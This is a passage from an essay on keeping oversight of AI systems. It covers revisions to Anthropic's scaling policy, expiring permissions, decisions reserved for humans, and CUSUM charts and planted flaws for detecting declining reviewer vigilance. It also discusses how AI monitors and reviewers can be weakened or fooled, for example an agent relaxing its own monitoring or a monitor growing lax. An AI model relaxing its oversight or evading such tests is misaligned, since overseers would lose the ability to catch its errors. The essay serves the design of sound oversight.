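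That standard turned out to be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the results were. In 2024, Anthropic had also doubled the interval between assessments from three months to six because its teams were spending their time repeating tests instead of improving them.

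Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months, regardless of how much the models have changed, and has no fourfold trigger. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks. A schedule is simple to enforce, but reports don't come sooner when progress speeds up, as they would with a fourfold trigger. The extra analyses could make up for this, but they depend on what Anthropic judges to be significant.

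Each risk report must also explain noteworthy changes in safeguards since the previous report. Because the baseline moves with each report, a reader who wants to know the total change has to compare several of them. Comparing versions of the policy itself is easier because Anthropic publishes the earlier versions with the changes marked.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research, by contrast, uses a fixed baseline. One way to meet it is to double both the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 81. Suppose AI makes each generation's progress 20% faster than the last. A company that compared each generation only with the one before would never see an increase of more than 20%,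 but by the fourth generation progress would be twice as fast as it was without AI.

Anthropic decided in November that it had met this threshold. In its 10 November filing, quoted in Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that the decision is consistent with Anthropic's statement a day earlier that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain about that.

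The difference matters because the policy requires an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only if the report covers a model that crosses the threshold. If no existing model does, Anthropic may not have to commission that review yet. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy doesn't automatically require such a pause.

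### Limits that people move

A fixed limit doesn't restrain growth if people keep raising it. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit on US government debt more than 75 times since 1960. The limit didn't keep the debt down, but each change required a public vote, so politicians still had to take responsibility for the total.

Anthropic has revised its limits as its models approached them. Until February 2026, its policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable, whatever other companies did. The current version treats many of the strictest safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone. The company also reworded its threshold for automated research in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a large speedup from AI doesn't count if other factors keep overall progress steady. Four months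 later, Anthropic announced that it had met even this narrower threshold.

The company's reason for the larger change was that some of the strongest protections might be impossible without help from governments or competitors. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, accepts that admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

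Openness about policy changes makes it easier to judge whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) opens with a section on what changed in the policy since the previous report, including the thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. An institution could go further and have a different group approve any change to a limit before anyone knows which proposal will benefit. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a trust meant to represent the company's long-term mission.

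### Approvals that expire

A permission with an expiry date ends unless someone argues for keeping it, rather than continuing until someone objects. Expiry dates would help with coding agents, whose users keep adding permissions and seldom remove any.

Renewal can become a habit, though. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave US intelligence agencies several surveillance powers with expiry dates, then repeatedly renewed one that covered business records. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using that power to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When it next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection. The expiry date had made little difference while most members knew little about how the agency used the power, but after the disclosure it forced them to decide whether that use should continue.

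Deadlines can also slip. The EU's approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the safety review was late, so the European Commission extended the approval for a year and then renewed it for ten. A hospital that no longer had enough staff to work without an AI system would be under even more pressure to extend the system's permission. The renewal process should therefore include a check, well before the deadline, that people could still take over.

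The number of renewals matters too. Suppose a company's agents have 60 permissions that each last six months. A reviewer has to consider 120 renewals a year, about one every two working days, and will probably start approving them without much thought. If all 60 expire on the same day, the reviewer can compare the whole set with the ten permissions the agents had at first. The review would take longer, but it would cover the total set of permissions, which separate renewals don't.

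### Decisions reserved for people

An institution can set limits that don't require any counting by listing *reserved decisions*, which it commits to leaving to humans however good its AI systems become. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to publish such lists. They suggest including decisions about expensive training runs, releasing a model inside or outside the company, shutting down agents, and weakening the oversight of agents in any way.

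The decision to relax monitoring is probably the most important of these, because an agent that can relax its own monitoring can affect every later decision. It is also easy to overlook. Pistillo and colleagues note that Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power, but not deciding whether to relax monitoring.

Anthropic's current policy in effect reserves a few decisions for people, though its rules cover only formal authority. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each risk report, and the officer must approve relevant decisions about developing or releasing models. If the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its competitors' models are already dangerous, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

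A rule can also cover effective authority, as European data protection law does. It generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has serious consequences for them. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay a loan. Banks make the final decision, so SCHUFA could argue that its software decided nothing. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing the score is an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A hospital that applied the same test to its warfarin tool would have to check how often doctors depart from the proposed dose, and whether they do so when they should.

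Pistillo and colleagues also want companies to report every case in which an agent made a decision reserved for people, and to show that the people in charge form their own judgement. Without such evidence, a list of reserved decisions may ensure only that a person signs off on each one.

### When a limit blocks an improvement

Limits on totals can stop good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the institution has let its catch rate fall from 90% to 85%, the lowest it allows, in exchange for five minor conveniences. The system makes errors in 2% of its actions and reviewers catch 85% of them, so 30 errors per 10,000 actions get through. Someone then proposes a new version that makes half as many errors but lowers the catch rate to 84%. Only 16 errors would get through, fewer than the 20 at the beginning, but the 85% floor forbids the change.

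The order of the proposals caused this problem. The first five changes used up the allowance, just as the first factories in an area can use up its air-quality increment. A limit on the errors that get through would have worked better here, since the institution would have refused the conveniences and accepted the new version. But to apply that limit, the institution would have to know the system's true error rate, which a reviewer who misses errors can't supply. The catch rate also still matters for rare disasters, which may not show up in an average.

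Safety rules can discourage improvements in other ways. The FDA's guidance generally requires a new application even when a manufacturer changes a device to make it significantly safer. A company may then put off the change, leaving patients with the older version for longer. The agency reduces this delay by approving plans in advance for changes the company can foresee.

An institution can avoid some of these drawbacks by treating most limits as triggers for a full review instead of bans. The reviewers would compare the proposed arrangement with the original one, and could approve the better system on condition that the institution reverses one of the earlier changes it made for convenience. They should keep the original baseline on file even after they approve a new limit. Otherwise the next review will measure from 84%, and nobody will have to account for the six points already lost.

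## Tests that reveal a slow decline in oversight

A minimum catch rate protects a hospital only if somebody measures the rate, and a gradual fall is easy to miss in monthly results. Suppose the hospital plants 100 flaws a month among the cases a reviewer checks. The reviewer catches 80% of them at first, and the rate then falls by one percentage point a month. Random variation typically shifts a monthly result by 4 points (the standard error, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100)), so each one-point fall looks like noise.

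The difference between two monthly results is even noisier, with a standard error of about 5.7 points. A manager who compares each month with the last and reacts only to a change of three standard errors would need to see a 17-point fall in a single month. After three years, the reviewer will catch only 44% of the flaws, but the expected monthly change will still be one point.

### Adding up small shortfalls

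A *Shewhart chart*, developed for factories by the engineer Walter Shewhart in the 1920s, compares each result with a fixed target and usually raises an alarm when a result is three standard errors away. For this reviewer the limit is 68%, which the expected catch rate reaches in month 12. This is much better than comparing neighbouring months, but the chart still tests each month separately, so eleven below-target results in a row don't trigger an alarm if each is above 68%.

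In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the shortfalls. His *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, for a falling catch rate is

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + (T − xₙ) − k),

where T is the target, xₙ is the result in month n, and k is an allowance for small variations. The sum starts at zero and raises an alarm when it passes a limit, h. Subtracting k keeps ordinary noise from piling up, and the zero prevents a run of good months from building up credit that would hide a later decline. With a target of 80, an allowance of 2 points and a limit of 20, the reviewer's expected results give:

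| Month | Catch rate | Shortfall from 80% | Shortfall minus allowance | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 78% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 77% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 76% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 75% | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 74% | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 7 | 73% | 7 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 72% | 8 | 6 | 21 |

The cumulative sum raises an alarm in month 8, four months before the Shewhart chart. The lead would usually be shorter in practice, because random variation can push a single result below 68% early. The Shewhart chart has about an even chance of raising an alarm by month 9, and the cumulative sum by month 7 or 8.

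The cumulative sum has a much larger advantage when a decline is small and then stops. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives the average number of results each chart needs to detect a lasting change. Its cumulative sum uses the same settings as the example, an allowance of half a standard error and a limit of five, but both of the paper's charts are also set up to detect improvements.

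| Lasting fall in the catch rate | Shewhart chart | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 months | 465 months |
| 2 points | 155 months | 38 months |
| 4 points | 44 months | 10 months |
| 8 points | 6.3 months | 4.0 months |
| 12 points | 2.0 months | 2.6 months |

If the reviewer slips from 80% to 76% and stays there, the Shewhart chart takes almost four years on average to detect the drop, and the cumulative sum takes ten months. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster after a sudden large fall, so factories often run both. Engineers use the cumulative sum mainly for gradual shifts, according to *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013).

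The method depends on keeping the target fixed. Suppose the hospital updates its AI system every six months and restarts the chart each time, with the latest catch rate as the new target. The expected sum reaches 10 by the sixth month, and then the restart returns it to zero. After 30 months the catch rate has fallen to 50% without triggering an alarm.

The target also has to be accurate. If a reviewer's true rate is 76% but a lucky first test gives 80%, the chart will probably raise an alarm within a year even though nothing has changed. A first test with 1,000 flaws would reduce the standard error to about 1.3 points.

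### Planted threats and test samples

Airports have long used seeded flaws. *Threat image projection* adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. Managers at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) must check the results every month and retrain screeners who fall below a target, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The planted threats also give screeners something to find, which helps counter the low-prevalence effect.

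The TSA keeps its detection rates secret, but CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from an airport security research centre, describes a study that used this kind of data. When screeners had a high workload, their hit rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then declined faster as the shift went on. A monthly average would hide this pattern, so a hospital that plants flaws should record how long the reviewer had been working when each one appeared.

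The TSA also sends undercover testers through checkpoints with hidden weapons or fake bombs. In 2015, it hired a contractor to repeat local officials' tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, and the TSA concluded that its earlier pass rates had probably been too high. Local officials had struggled to find testers the screeners wouldn't recognise.

The problem persisted after the TSA redesigned its programme. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared tests by local officials with tests by a headquarters team over three six-month periods. In all three, checkpoint screeners did better against the local testers, and the gap exceeded the TSA's limit for reliable results. One screener explained that officials at their airport always used the same test bag. For checked baggage, however, the difference between the two teams' results was within that limit.

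Testing can lead to improvements but doesn't guarantee them. After analysing covert tests in early 2016, the TSA tried having passengers take larger electronic devices out of their bags, and screeners detected more threats during the trial. However, the inspector general's office at the Department of Homeland Security told Congress in *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019) that its 2014 tests had found no improvement in checked-baggage screening since 2009. The TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training in the meantime.

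US clinical laboratories face a similar test. Alongside patients' samples, they must analyse samples whose results are known to the tester but not to them, or risk sanctions. For most substances, federal rules require five samples three times a year, and a laboratory passes a round if it gets at least four right. As with the cumulative sum, several small tests together provide evidence that a single test can't. A laboratory that is right 90% of the time has about a 92% chance of passing a round. One that is right only 70% of the time still has about a 53% chance, but its chance of passing all three rounds in a year is about 15%.

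Laboratory staff usually know which samples are tests, though they don't know the correct results. These tests can reveal a faulty machine or method, but they are a weaker measure of how carefully staff work on an ordinary day.

### Testing the whole chain of review

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws throughout their agents' work and measure how many get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Testing the monitors and the reviewers separately could miss a weakness in how they work together.

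Suppose a company plants 1,000 flaws, such as code changes that give an attacker a hidden way in. The monitors flag 900, an automatic filter passes 450 of these to people, and the people recognise 360. The monitors caught 90% of the flaws and the people caught 80% of those they saw, but the company caught only 36% overall. At Anthropic, people read about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts that monitors flag each week, so the filter matters a great deal.

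Apollo Research has tested part of this chain, first on Anthropic's auto mode and later on OpenAI's equivalent, Codex auto-review. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for those reviewers as future work.

AI reviewers need repeated tests too, because they can become less careful. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check short briefs that another model had drafted from company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The experiment used one model, and its instructions spelled out the costs of checking and of missing an error, so other monitors may react differently. Still, a company could weaken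 its monitor just by telling it that the agents have improved.

Pistillo and colleagues also propose putting flawed proposals before the people who make reserved decisions. For example, an agent might recommend releasing a model without mentioning a failed safety test. The company would measure how often people override such recommendations. It would have to include sound proposals too, since an executive who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. It would also need a way to cancel any flawed proposal that somebody approved.

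No company has results from this proposed test, which would produce little data. If executives overrode eight out of ten planted proposals in a year, the standard error of the override rate would be almost 13 percentage points. The test might show that executives approve nearly everything, but it would take years to detect a gradual decline.

### Working without the system

A doctor who can recognise a wrong dose may no longer be able to work out the right one. To find out whether its staff could take over a task, a hospital has to let them do it without the AI system occasionally.

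The results are most useful if the hospital chooses those cases at random, because staff may otherwise pick the easy ones. Someone who doesn't know which cases involved AI should then check all of them for errors, as Lijo recommends for measuring the time AI saves.

In a 2025 study of experienced programmers, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one averages the tasks. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. A hospital with similar data could learn how well its doctors work on average without AI, but not which patients would be worse off without it.

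METR's study compared aided and unaided work during a single period. To detect a loss of skill, a hospital would have to repeat the unaided work over months or years. The colonoscopy studies are the closest evidence that such tests can work, but their conflicting results show how hard the tests are to interpret. To detect a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided procedures before the change and another 820 after it. Hospitals could pool their results, but the average might hide a serious decline at one of them.

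Unaided work can also help explain a falling catch rate. If a doctor misses more planted errors but still chooses doses well without the tool, the problem is more likely attention than skill, and the hospital could give that doctor fewer orders to check. If the doctor does worse at both, more practice may help. But unaided work can't replace planted errors as a test, since a skilled doctor may still sign whatever the tool proposes.

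### A reviewer who approved none of it

Neither test can settle whether the institution should have handed over so much authority. That requires a review of the whole history, preferably by someone who approved none of it. People who approved earlier steps have reputations to protect, and they may remember why they agreed to a change but forget the conditions they attached.

Before reading any of the reasons for the changes, this reviewer could compare the original arrangement with the current one and ask whether it would have been sensible to go from one to the other in a single step. The reviewer could then go through the approvals in order and check whether the safeguards each one depended on still exist. In the example of the city agency that pays housing benefits, this would reveal that the privacy office had relied on caseworkers whose jobs the finance department later cut.

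Besides the approvals, the reviewer needs records of workloads, staffing, software changes, and every test result since the start. If the number of orders per doctor has risen from 20 to 200 without a vote, for example, the minutes will not record it.

The evidence for this kind of review is indirect. The Challenger commission pieced together a history of O-ring damage that the people who approved the launch hadn't known, but its investigators already knew which part had failed. A reviewer working before an accident has to find the important pattern among many harmless ones.

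The airport tests are better evidence that independence matters, because outsiders and local officials ran the same kind of test at the same airports and got different results. But that evidence is about measuring performance, not judging past decisions. A direct test would have independent reviewers and the original approvers review the same series of approvals, then compare what each group found.

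Independence is also of limited use without access. An internal auditor may see more than an outsider but have less freedom to criticise.

### When the tests mislead

People and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test, so Pistillo and colleagues expect planted flaws to overstate how many real ones reviewers catch. A constant overstatement would have little effect on a cumulative sum, which measures change. But the overstatement would grow if reviewers gradually learned to recognise the planted flaws. Their score could then stay at 80%, or even rise, while they caught fewer and fewer real errors.

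The TSA's headquarters inspectors test several checkpoints at once and leave after the first round, because word of a test spreads quickly. A hospital could regularly have someone outside the department plant new flaws for staff to catch.

Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than real ones. In baggage screening, a screener can recognize a test image because it looks pasted into the bag. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, warn that visible artifacts and implausible scenes could make the tests less effective. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large collection of representative threats and pooling enough results before judging any one screener.

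Changing the collection can change how hard the test is, which makes scores from different times difficult to compare. The TSA may replace an image that nearly everyone detects with a harder one, and it re-examines images that people often miss in case they are unrealistically difficult. Both practices make sense, but if officials remove difficult images whenever screeners start to miss them, the average score can stay level while the screeners get worse. Keeping some of the test flaws secret and unchanged for years would allow a consistent comparison, as long as reviewers don't come to recognise them.

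An average can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose two of the 100 flaws each month imitate a potentially fatal mistake. A reviewer could miss both every month, catch all the others and score 98%. Reporting the dangerous flaws separately would reveal these misses, but the separate score would be based on only 24 cases a year.

Seeded flaws also can't be used to measure how often the system makes such a mistake. If it happens once in 100,000 cases, a year without one proves very little, just as Utah's clean review periods would prove little about rare errors. Testers also can't plant a realistic copy of a failure that nobody has imagined. For catastrophic errors, a good test score is therefore a weak reason to remove other safeguards, such as a hard limit on the dose.

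Finally, some test results may be missing. GAO found that almost 14% of US airports reported no threat-projection data in 2013, largely because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines. GAO (2016) made a recommendation about the missing data, which GAO now lists as implemented. A hospital could create a similar gap by suspending its tests during an upgrade, just when the reviewers' work is changing.

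### Acting on an alarm

Between 2015 and September 2018, the TSA's inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a process that the agency had created to fix them. GAO found that the process had formally resolved none of them, although the TSA closed one after two years because an office had changed its policy. For three of the weaknesses, the TSA took four, five and seven months to make anyone responsible. GAO reported later in 2019 that the TSA had since added deadlines to the process, including one for naming a person to lead the work.

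AI companies could face the same problem on a larger scale. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. At that pace, reviewing them all would take almost two years. The company could reassign staff in an emergency, but the agents might keep acting in the meantime. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to measure the time from an agent's action to the repair, not just to the first flag.

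An institution also has to plan for false alarms. One chart with the settings above produces a false alarm about once every 39 years, but 50 reviewers with a chart each would produce one about every nine months. If every alarm halted the AI system, managers would soon want to raise the limit. A less disruptive first response is to give the reviewer 400 more planted flaws. This reduces the standard error to about 2 percentage points, which is usually enough to distinguish 72% from 80%.

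The hospital should decide how it will respond to an apparent decline before it starts the chart. It might require the pharmacy director to arrange the larger test within two weeks and, if that confirms the decline, assign a second person to check the reviewer's cases until the catch rate recovers. The director would need the authority to order this without another committee vote, and enough staff to carry it out.
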